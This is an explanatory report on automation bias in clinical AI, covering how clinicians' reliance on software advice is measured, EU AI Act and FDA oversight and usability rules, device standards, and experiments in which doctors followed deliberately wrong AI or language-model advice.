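| | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 76 | 68 |
| Right advice rejected (of 80) | 4 | 12 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 16 | 4 |
| Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | 4 | 16 |
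| Agreement with the system | 92 | 72 |
| Correct decisions | 80 | 84 |

A agrees with the system far more often and would probably report more trust in it. A hospital that judged its staff by agreement or reported trust would prefer A, although B makes more correct decisions. A does no better than someone who accepts every recommendation without looking at the patient.

B is better than A at telling good advice from bad. If A had accepted 92 recommendations at random, A could expect about 75 correct decisions, so A's judgement added about 5. If B had accepted 72 at random, B could expect about 63, so B's judgement added about 21. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction more formally. It compares people with an ideal decision-maker who faces the same task, and distinguishes losses caused by following advice too often or too rarely from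 losses caused by failing to tell cases apart.

A could still be the safer clinician. B rejects 8 more pieces of right advice than A and accepts 12 fewer pieces of wrong advice, so A does less harm overall if rejecting right advice is more than 1.5 times as harmful as accepting wrong advice. That could be true of sepsis, where a missed case may be fatal and an unnecessary blood test is a minor nuisance. It would be less likely if the advice were to give a dialysis patient a large dose of fluid.

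A single score can hide this trade-off. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). Anyone who reports reliance should therefore give both error rates.

Behavioural measures of reliance work only if someone knows the right answer, which doctors may still dispute after a patient with suspected sepsis has gone home. Real decisions also involve more than accepting or rejecting advice. Hart's patient needed someone to reject the fluids and think of dopamine, but a count of rejected advice would record only the rejection.

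A test may also include too few errors to measure reliance precisely. With 20 wrong recommendations, B's true rate of accepting wrong advice could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%. If the system were right 98% of the time, a tester would need about 1,000 cases to find 20 errors. Testers can plant errors instead, but clinicians who see many of them may become more suspicious than they would be on a ward, and the test would then understate how often they accept wrong advice.

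### Awareness of automation bias in law

The AI Act sets no limit for either error rate. Article 14 requires providers to enable the people who oversee a high-risk system to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this requirement puts too much weight on awareness and neglects the causes of the bias.

Psychologists have linked automation bias to tiredness, workload, task difficulty, training, accountability, the social environment and interface design. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the hospital controls most of the other factors. Yet Article 14 places the duty on the provider. Laux and Ruschemeier would extend it to hospitals through Article 26, which requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 26 does not mention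 automation bias, so they call this reading only plausible.

They also worry that providers will think it is enough to warn users. The maker of a sepsis alert could add a sentence about automation bias to its manual without reducing the forty alerts a tired nurse gets each night. Laux and Ruschemeier reply that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a warning that has no effect should not be enough.

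Warnings against over-reliance can also make people trust software too little. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, but people also reject good advice from software, especially after seeing it make a mistake. A provider worried about compliance might fill the screen with warnings that the system's output may be wrong. This could turn A into B, but it could also lead a clinician to reject right and wrong advice alike.

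Enforcement would be difficult too, because awareness is a state of mind and a single bad decision rarely proves bias, as the charge nurse's order in Nevada illustrates. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the provider told the staff or check the timing of staff decisions for signs of inattention. A log showing that a nurse accepted thirty recommendations, each within two seconds, would suggest inattention, though the nurse may have assessed the patients beforehand.

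They propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people interact with AI, including biases other than automation bias. The duty could then change as evidence accumulates, but makers would have to guess which studies count, and the causes and remedies of these biases are still uncertain.

The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, appeared after Laux and Ruschemeier's article and seems to go further than the Act, because its clause on automation bias covers testing as well as awareness. The clause titles on DIN's contents page do not show whom the maker would have to test, or whether testing is required or only recommended. This clause and the next both start on page 21, so awareness and testing together get less than a page. That is enough space to require a test but probably not to describe one in detail. An earlier clause on overload may cover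 part of the context that Laux and Ruschemeier found missing.

### Process checks and measured outcomes

An auditor could check the oversight process or measure its results. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* gives examples of both. Using a checklist, an auditor might check whether the overseers know that they tend to over-trust AI, whether they have had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed errors, stepped in when necessary and overrode bad outputs correctly.

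Process checks are cheap, and a small company can carry them out without hiring psychologists. The maker knows in advance what it has to do, and the checks can cover failures too rare to appear in any affordable test. They also involve only things the maker controls, whereas a test result depends partly on the hospital and may not hold after a software update or a change of staff.

Clinician A's results are a reason to measure outcomes, because A could attend the training, sign a form about automation bias and still accept 16 of 20 wrong recommendations. *How to Test for Compliance* also warns that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could pass, because a company can always justify its choices afterwards. A company would find it harder to explain away a count of the wrong recommendations that clinicians accepted.

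The paper suggests combining the two, for example by running an empirical test when a checklist gives no clear result. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong, as it would for A. The harm a wrong recommendation could do is a better reason to require a test. A checklist could be enough for a tool that suggests appointment times, but a tool that leads to large doses of fluid or insulin should need measured results.

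A well-designed test could also help divide responsibility, a problem that troubles Laux and Ruschemeier. Suppose nurses work through simulated cases on a quiet shift and a busy one. If they accept 4 of 20 wrong recommendations on the quiet shift and 12 of 20 on the busy one, the likely cause is workload, which the hospital can do most to change. If they accept 12 on both, the interface or the training is a more likely cause. The maker can run such a test before sale, but only the hospital knows how busy its shifts are.

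A general standard cannot set one pass mark for every product, but it could require the maker to set a limit for each error before the test, justify both limits in its risk analysis, and publish the test results alongside the model's accuracy.

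## Applying the standards to medical devices and clinical software

Makers of medical devices already test their products on users before sale, and most follow IEC 62366-1. The standard describes a process in which the maker studies the users, identifies the mistakes they could make, designs the interface to prevent them, and tests the result. It sets no maximum error rate. The process covers usability only "as it relates to safety" (IEC, *Application of usability engineering to medical devices*, 2015), so it does not address a screen that is annoying but harmless.

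The current version of IEC 62366-1 is edition 1.1, which combines the 2015 text with an amendment from June 2020. The amendment dealt with 22 issues and made no fundamental change to the process, according to VDE's *Application of usability engineering to medical devices* (2021). But Johner Institute's *IEC 62366-1:2015 new information on the usability standard* calls the changes significant for manufacturers, so a company with older files should compare them with the new text. The committee planned to leave the text unchanged until its stability date of 2026 (IEC, 2020), so a revision could follow soon.

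### Usability engineering for software that marks scans

Suppose a company sells software that examines chest CT scans and circles possible lung nodules, small growths that are occasionally early cancers. Regulators call this computer-aided detection.

The company starts with a *use specification*, which describes the patients, the part of the body, the users, the place of use and how the device works. The users are radiologists and trainees, some of whom read scans alone at night while colleagues keep phoning. The company also has to decide whether the circles appear from the start or only when radiologists switch them on after reading the scan. Reading first takes longer, but it leaves a record of what the radiologist thought before seeing the software's advice.

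Next, the company looks for *hazard-related use scenarios*, which are sequences of events during use that could lead to harm. Complaints about similar products are a good source.

| Use error | How it could happen | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a wrong mark | The software circles a blood vessel, and the radiologist reports a nodule | Needless scans or a biopsy, which can collapse a lung |
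| Rejects a correct mark | After a run of false marks, the radiologist dismisses a real nodule | Late diagnosis of cancer |
| Misses an unmarked nodule | The radiologist searches less carefully where there are no circles | Late diagnosis of cancer |
| Takes an unfinished analysis for a clear scan | The software is still working, and the screen shows no circles | Late diagnosis of cancer |

A radiologist's acceptance of a wrong mark fits the definition of a use error, even though the software made the original mistake. The company knows that some marks will be wrong and intends the radiologist to dismiss them, so accepting one leads to a result the company did not intend. If the company left this error out of its analysis, it would never test whether radiologists dismiss wrong marks, and the whole product depends on their doing so.

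The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, distinguishes two kinds of error in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Errors of commission occur when someone follows wrong advice, and errors of omission occur when someone fails to act because nothing prompted them. The first and third rows of the table are examples.

A harder case is a radiologist who ignores an instruction to read the scan first and switches the marks on at once to save time. IEC 62366-1 lets a maker identify risks from *abnormal use*, such as deliberate violations, but the process does not assess or reduce them. The FDA's latest definition makes it difficult for a company to put every shortcut in this category. According to Research Collective's *Revised human factors guidance*, abnormal use must be both deliberate and beyond any further reasonable control through the interface. The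 company could hide the marks until the radiologist records a first reading, so it can't easily claim that the shortcut is beyond its control.

*Interface design* turns the scenarios into checkable requirements. The screen might have to show "analysis not finished" in a different place and colour from "no marks found", and each circle might need a one-click dismiss button. Makers are supposed to prefer a safer design to a protective feature, and either to a warning or training. A line in the manual about over-reliance is therefore the weakest remedy, and a company that relies on one should explain why nothing better was practical.

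*Formative evaluation* takes place during development, to find problems while they are still cheap to fix. The company might ask five radiologists to read 20 scans on a prototype. If two of them mistake a blank screen for a clear scan, the company changes the status message and tests again. It might also find a problem nobody predicted, such as radiologists stopping their search as soon as they have dealt with the last circle.

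*Summative evaluation* comes at the end and uses the finished software, manual and training. The radiologists work through the dangerous scenarios by reading scans with wrong marks, missing marks and unfinished analyses. The company has to include these cases deliberately because, of the first three errors, a session with only correct marks would test only the second.

### What a test with fifteen people can show

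IEC 62366-1 leaves the number of participants to the maker. The original 2016 text of the FDA's main document, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), recommends at least 15 people from each distinct group of users. If trainees read scans differently enough from experienced radiologists to count as a separate group, the maker would need at least 30 participants.

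The FDA also recommends conditions that make the test harder to pass. The maker's employees should not normally take part. Participants should get the same training as real users, then wait an hour or more so that they have time to forget some of it. Observers record use errors and "close calls", in which a participant makes a dangerous mistake but recovers, and then ask what happened. If a serious error turns up, the maker has to show that its remedy works, even if the remedy is more training or a clearer manual.

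The agency revised this guidance on 3 August 2026, for the first time in ten years. It updated the definitions and removed an outline for reports, but did not fundamentally change what it expects of the tests, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026).

Fifteen participants are enough to reveal common errors but not rare ones. If an error affects a share *p* of users, the probability that at least one of *n* participants makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For an error that affects one user in ten, the probability with fifteen participants is 1 − 0.9^15, or about 79%.

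| Users affected | Chance that 15 participants reveal the error | Participants needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 96% | 14 |
| 1 in 10 | 79% | 29 |
| 1 in 20 | 54% | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 14% | 299 |

A test with 15 participants would probably miss an error that one user in a hundred makes, but if 5,000 radiologists used the software, about 50 of them would make it. Even if none of the 15 participants makes a particular error, the share of all users who would make it could plausibly be as high as 18%.

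According to the FDA, these tests are meant to find the causes of errors, not estimate error rates. Its guidance describes the test as mainly qualitative, with no numerical limit to meet. In one of its hypothetical examples, three participants flush an infusion line while it is still attached to the patient. Interviews reveal that the on-screen options confused them, and that two others who made no error had noticed the same problem. The maker redesigns the screen, and nobody makes the error in the next test. Knowing whether the true error rate was 10% or 30% would not have helped the maker much.

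The FDA chose a sample size of 15 partly because of a 2003 experiment by Laura Faulkner, in which 60 people used the same software. Groups of 15 drawn from the 60 found 97% of the known problems on average, and no group found fewer than 90%. The FDA cautions against treating such figures as a formula, since some people are much more likely than others to run into a given problem.

This answer is convincing when the screen is confusing, but less so when the software marks the wrong thing. The radiologist may have accepted the circled blood vessel only because it looks like a nodule. No redesign would remove that error completely, so the company does need to know how often it happens and on which scans.

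Testing each person on more cases helps a little. Suppose 15 radiologists each judge 10 wrong marks and accept them at a rate of one in a hundred. With 150 chances instead of 15, the probability of seeing at least one error rises from 14% to 78%. This calculation assumes that the chances are independent, but some radiologists trust the software more than others. Observers would also expect to see only one or two errors, which is too few for a useful estimate of the error rate. The company would need a separate, larger study of how accurately radiologists read scans with the software.

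### Degrees of autonomy and surgical robots

Software that circles nodules leaves every decision to the radiologist. For equipment that does more by itself, IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2017) gives manufacturers guidance on risk management and usability engineering. It is a technical report, IEC TR 60601-4-1, so it contains no requirements. Its catalogue entry lists the 2017 text as the latest edition.

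The report treats autonomy as the capacity to carry out a clinical function with little or no help from an operator. It divides the function into four parts: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one, and executing it. A maker can ask whether the product or the operator does each part.

| Part of the function | Closed-loop insulin pump | Robot that a surgeon steers |
|---|---|---|
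| Monitoring | Pump, through the glucose sensor | Surgeon, through the camera |
| Generating options | Pump | Surgeon |
| Selecting | Pump | Surgeon |
| Executing | Pump | Robot, following the surgeon's hands |

This is more useful than a single level of automation because it indicates which use errors to test. The pump's maker should worry most about a nurse who fails to notice a problem. The robot's maker should worry about a surgeon who moves the wrong instrument or loses track of one outside the camera's view. If a later version of the robot stitches a wound by itself, the surgeon will monitor it for those few minutes, and the maker will also have to test the handover.

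One annex gives example methods for classifying the degree of autonomy, and another explains how medical robots differ from other equipment. A machine that looks like a robot can have far less autonomy than a plain box beside the bed. The report applies to electrical equipment, so software that only reads scans is outside its scope, but the maker of such software could still ask the same four questions.

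IEC 80601-2-77 sets requirements for surgical robots. It is a *particular standard*, meaning it adds to or changes IEC 60601-1, the general safety standard for medical electrical equipment, for one type of product. It covers *basic safety* (freedom from unacceptable physical hazards such as electric shock) and *essential performance* (the functions whose loss would put the patient at unacceptable risk). Holding an instrument still when the surgeon lets go would probably count as essential performance. The wider IEC 60601 family relies on IEC 62366-1 for usability, so the manufacturer would still follow the process described above.

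The FDA's priorities for fiscal year 2027 include new guidance on surgical robots (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*), so US expectations for these devices may change.

### Human-factors evidence in an FDA submission

A company that has done all this work still has to decide how much of it to send to the regulator. The FDA finalised guidance on this question on 29 May 2026 and began to apply it on 1 August. Officials explained it in a webinar, FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026). The maker answers up to four questions:

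1. Is this a change to one of the maker's existing devices?
2. If so, does it affect the interface, users, uses, setting, training or labelling?
3. Does the device have critical tasks, meaning tasks in which an error could cause serious harm? For an existing device, does the change add or affect any?
4. Given the interface's history and complexity and the existing risk controls, should the FDA see a new summative evaluation?

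The answers put the submission in one of three categories. Category 1 needs only a conclusion and a short summary. Category 2 needs a reasoned case for not submitting a test. Category 3 needs a full report with the summative evaluation, which the FDA calls human factors validation testing.

The fourth question is new. Under the 2022 draft, every device with a relevant critical task went into Category 3. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, expects disputes about the new question because it is unclear whether a long record of safe use excuses a complex interface. She advises companies to have their test results ready even if they think they don't need to submit them.

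In an FDA example close to the scan software, a company improves the algorithm of a product that detects lesions in the gut and leaves the interface unchanged. The agency puts this change in Category 1, and its sample answer is two paragraphs long.

That may be too lenient for AI. Suppose an update to the nodule software cuts false marks from four per scan to one. Radiologists who had learned to doubt the circles might accept them more readily, including the wrong ones. The most important use error in the company's analysis could then become more common, even though the screen looked the same. The FDA would normally examine the new algorithm's accuracy elsewhere in the submission, but it could not detect this change in use error from accuracy figures for the software alone.

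The officials stressed that the categories determine what a maker submits, not what it should test. A careful company would therefore repeat the planted cases after such an update and keep the results. Lenz thinks FDA inspectors may start asking for these records.

### When a clinician can review the recommendation

Some decision support software avoids FDA review altogether because US law does not count it as a medical device. In 2016 Congress set four conditions, and the software has to meet them all:

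- It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

The nodule software fails the first condition. A sepsis alert is less clear-cut, because it may use only ordinary entries in a patient's record. The FDA still lists sepsis alarm software as a device, because it gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision. An alert like the one Adam Hart received fits that description.

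Time is central to the fourth condition. The FDA reasons that automation bias gets worse in urgent situations because people have no time to consider other information. The agency regulates a program that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours, but does not intend to regulate one that uses the same data to estimate a patient's future risk of such events.

For less urgent software, the FDA recommends that the maker identify the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and describe in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm. The output should also give relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing or unexpected data. This is close to the notice about dialysis that would have helped Hart. The FDA also warns against information overload and recommends putting the information most important to the decision first.

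A large training dataset does not make up for poor disclosure. In one FDA example, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests what to do after a mammogram. The FDA still classifies it as a device because the physician can't see which inputs it used, how the training cases were distributed, or which variables drove the recommendation.

The condition gives companies a strong reason to explain their software, since a product that meets all four conditions avoids the cost of FDA review. But a clinician only has to be able to review the recommendation. A physician might have every study and input on the screen and still accept the suggestion in two seconds. The FDA notes that developers may sometimes need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the condition. If a developer decides that no test is necessary, the agency may never see the product.

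The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and corrected it on 29 January. The main change is that the agency will now generally not enforce device requirements for software that offers a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions (Covington, *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance*, 2026). Lawyers disagree about how much has changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the updates incremental, whereas Gonzalez and Newberger, in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), consider them more than minor and find it unusual that the agency did not ask for public comment first.

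A single recommendation also makes independent review harder, because a physician shown only one antibiotic is prompted to accept or reject it rather than compare it with alternatives.

### Guidance on machine learning and generative AI

In June 2024, the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published principles on transparency for machine-learning devices. The principles cover who needs information about a device, why they need it, what it should include, and where, when and how to provide it. The guidance on timing is the most useful addition for the nodule software. If the company never tested the software on patients who have had lung surgery, a radiologist needs to know this while reading such a patient's scan, and a sentence in the manual would come too early. The principles are advice and do not specify a test.

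The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a draft from January 2025, is more detailed. It covers the whole life of a product and what its maker should submit, with appendices on usability evaluation and on model cards, which briefly summarize what a model does and how well it performs. The draft is labeled "Not for Implementation", so a company can use it to anticipate the FDA's questions but can't treat it as settled policy. The agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027 include AI and surgical robots.

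Makers can also have planned updates authorised in advance. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a company describes the changes it expects to make to its model and how it will test each one. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. The nodule company's plan could include repeating the wrong-mark test, which would partly fix the weakness in the Category 1 example.

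Generative AI is at an earlier stage. The FDA issued a discussion paper in August 2026 and asked for comments. The paper proposes to assess risk on two scales, how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports this approach. An assistant that explains a diagnosis to a patient would rank low on the first scale, and one that orders drugs would rank high on both.

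| FDA document | Latest step | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Human-factors process | Revised August 2026 | Final guidance |
| Human-factors content of submissions | Finalised May 2026, applied from August 2026 | Final guidance |
| Clinical decision support | Revised January 2026 | Final guidance |
| Planned changes to AI devices | Current edition August 2025 | Final guidance |
| AI-enabled device software | Published January 2025 | Draft guidance |
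| Transparency of machine-learning devices | Published June 2024 | Guiding principles |
| Generative AI devices | Published August 2026 | Discussion paper |

Even final guidance does not bind companies, which can use another approach if it satisfies the law.

### Medical devices under the EU's AI Act

In Europe, the nodule software comes under two sets of rules. One of them, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), already applies. A parallel regulation, the IVDR, covers laboratory tests. The MDR requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use errors as far as possible, taking into account users' training and where they will use the device. Manufacturers normally show that they have done this with a file prepared under IEC 62366-1.

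The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, including transparency (Article 13) and human oversight (Article 14). A medical device is high-risk under the Act if it is an AI system or contains one as a safety component, and if an independent body has to assess it before sale. Software that helps diagnose cancer normally needs such an assessment, so the nodule software would be high-risk. The company can combine its documents for both laws, and the same body checks them together.

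Industry associations wanted AI devices to be subject only to the device rules, and the European Parliament proposed a change in that direction. The final Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 law that amended the AI Act, did not adopt it. As Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains, AI devices remain subject to both the device rules and the AI Act.

The Omnibus delayed the high-risk requirements for AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. For stand-alone systems on the Act's own list of high-risk uses, it delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. That list includes systems for triaging emergency patients, so a company that sells one should check whether the earlier date applies, even if its product is also a medical device.

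During the delay, the MDR's duty on use errors still gives patients some protection, but it was written for devices in general. A company could meet it with a good test of buttons and messages and never measure how often radiologists accept a wrong mark. From August 2028, that omission will be harder to defend because the AI Act explicitly refers to automation bias.

### The eight principles and BS 30440

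The Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors, the British professional body for the field, takes a broader view than the device rules. Mark Sujan and colleagues set out eight principles for healthcare AI in a 2021 white paper for the institute. The questions below apply these principles to the nodule software.

| Principle | A question for the hospital or maker |
|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Do radiologists still look at the whole scan? |
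| Workload | Does dismissing false marks take longer than the software saves? |
| Automation bias | What stops a tired radiologist from accepting every circle? |
| Explanation and trust | Can a radiologist find out why the software marked an area? |
| Human-AI teaming | Do the marks appear at a useful point in the reading? |
| Training | Do trainees still learn to find nodules without help? |
| Relationships between staff and patients | Who explains to a patient that the software and the radiologist disagreed? |
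| Ethical issues | Does the software miss more nodules in some groups of patients? |

A summative evaluation could at least partly answer the questions on automation bias and explanation. It would show almost nothing about training, because a trainee's skills develop over years and the test lasts an afternoon. Workload is also difficult to judge in a quiet test room. A hospital would have to study the effects on training and workload in clinical use, as in the early clinical studies covered by the DECIDE-AI reporting guideline.

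The principles recommend what to consider but give an auditor little to check. BS 30440, which the British Standards Institution published in 2023, is better suited to auditing. It is a specification for validating healthcare AI, and it covers a product from the first idea through development, validation and deployment to monitoring. An outside auditor can assess its criteria, which include clinical benefit, performance, safe integration into clinical work, ethics and fair outcomes.

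Sujan also helped to develop BS 30440, and the eight principles' influence is clearest in its criterion on clinical work. To meet that criterion, a company has to consider how its product fits into the work of the people who use it, as well as how accurate its model is. That fit is the common theme of the principles. The standard does not reproduce them one by one, though, so a certificate would not show that anyone had asked about trainees' skills.

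BS 30440 is voluntary, and certification does not replace approval under the device rules. A hospital buying the nodule software could still use the standard by asking for the auditor's report as well as the certificate. The report should show whether the company watched radiologists at work or only described how it expected them to use the product.

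## Controlled experiments on clinicians' reliance on AI

Researchers can study which clinicians accept wrong AI advice by deliberately including it with old scans or with vignettes, which are short written cases that give a patient's history and test results. A hospital can't do this with patients it is treating. These experiments test several features that the standards and the AI Act call for, including explanations, stated confidence, warnings, training and the freedom to override.

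Clinicians in these experiments often followed wrong advice that they were free to ignore, and explanations rarely prevented this. Signals that flagged doubtful advice worked better, although withholding the advice altogether led to other errors. In some tasks, clinicians instead ignored correct advice.

### Early experiments, 2023 and 2024

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product, making its first 10 suggestions correct to build its credibility and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

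*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, breaks down the results by readers' experience. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. These gaps may overstate the harm from wrong suggestions, because they also include any help from right ones. Still, even very experienced readers misjudged more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggested showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making sure they feel accountable for their decisions.

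Regulators were already calling for explanations as a safeguard, and Sarah Jabbour's team at the University of Michigan tested them in an experiment published the same year. The team randomised hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see AI predictions with explanations (226 people) or without them (231), according to The Hospitalist. The clinicians read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. For three of the vignettes, the predictions came from a deliberately biased model.

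Without AI, the clinicians were 73% accurate, according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the biased predictions lowered their accuracy by more than 11 percentage points, or by about 9 points when explanations were included. The explanations gave clinicians good reason to doubt the model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how they showed the model using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. With the standard model, predictions and explanations together raised accuracy by over 4 points, but explanations meant as a safeguard also have to work when the model is wrong.

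Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, studied what doctors do with an AI's explanations while making treatment decisions. They put 19 intensive-care doctors in a simulation suite with a mannequin, working monitors and an experimenter playing the nurse. In each scenario, the doctor chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctor then saw an AI recommendation with four kinds of explanation and could change the doses. Eye-tracking glasses recorded where the doctor looked.

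Doctors looked at the AI screen more when its recommendation was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) against 704 when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. The explanations drew an average of 94 fixations in unsafe scenarios and 75 in safe ones. That difference could be chance, but with 19 doctors the experiment was too small to rule out a real one. The doctors apparently noticed that something was wrong, but there is no sign that they used the explanations to work out what. Because all four explanations appeared at once, the experiment can't show whether one of them would have worked better alone.

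### Wrong advice from language models

A language model can state a wrong diagnosis as fluently as a right one. Qazi and colleagues tested how doctors with AI training handle such errors in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). All 44 doctors, recruited in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

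The doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). This is an average over six cases, including three in which the advice had no errors. If the flawed advice did no harm in those three, it lowered scores by about 28 points in the others. Consulting the model was voluntary, but about 70% of the doctors in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

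A large problem remained in the trial even after doctors had 20 hours of training, which matters for any maker that plans to meet its duties on automation bias through a training course. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, and untrained doctors might have done worse, so it does not show that training is useless.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) offers a good way to separate over-reliance from mistakes doctors would have made anyway. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened and generated diagnoses in every consultation, but displayed them in only some.

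When the assistant was wrong, doctors' first diagnoses matched its suggestion 55.8% of the time if they had seen it and 38.8% if they had not. More than two-thirds of the agreement would therefore probably have happened anyway. The remaining 17 percentage points look like over-reliance, but the result was not statistically significant.

The assistant still helped overall. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and at least one was correct in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, a gain of 12.3 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 22.6). However, the doctors without it were not allowed to look anything up, so the gain could be smaller in ordinary practice. One author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

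### Explanations that doctors can check

How an AI explains its diagnosis can matter more than whether it explains it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists were given 20 cases each, each with a short history and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with short reasons, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

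Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points over no AI (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2). The plain diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance. The radiologists' agreement with the model helps explain the difference. The table shows how often their diagnosis matched the model's, or the first item on its list.

| Format | Right diagnosis, right explanation | Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation |
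|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | No cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists shown the list did worst when the model was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of others. This is awkward for designers because a list also appears to encourage radiologists to consider several diagnoses, which is normally good practice.

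Step-by-step reasoning looks less helpful in this table than in the overall result. Radiologists who saw it followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw only a diagnosis. They also accepted right diagnoses as readily when the reasoning was faulty as when it was sound, which is odd if they were checking the steps. They may have recognised the right answer from the scan and ignored the reasoning.

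Part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, in 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis, and in 65% when only the first diagnosis on its list was counted. The advantage disappeared when the researchers kept only cases in which the model was equally right or wrong in every format. But that comparison excluded many of the cases where advice could make a difference, and a separate analysis that adjusted for the model's correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against showing clinicians a list of diagnoses than it is for showing them step-by-step reasoning.

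Visual explanations have a weaker record. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. The last increase was not significant. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), explanations helped, but the researchers showed only correct advice, so the clinicians had no errors to reject.

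*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research that accounts for much of this pattern. Explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's output is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A map on a brain scan shows a surgeon where the model found something, but the surgeon still has to read that area, which was the original task. Such a map may make a prediction more persuasive without making it easier to check. By contrast, a nurse could check a notice about dialysis on a sepsis alert in seconds by looking for a catheter.

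### Cancers without a mark

A finding that the AI misses is harder for a radiologist to check than a wrong mark, because there is no mark to examine. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a University of Nottingham experiment, published in July 2026, that studied both kinds of error. Ten readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI product, while cameras tracked their eyes.

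For cancers that the software had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. They also fixated on these images slightly less often when using the software, 0.44 times a second compared with 0.47. But they did better with the software on cancer-free mammograms that it had wrongly marked, correctly clearing 39% compared with 21% without it.

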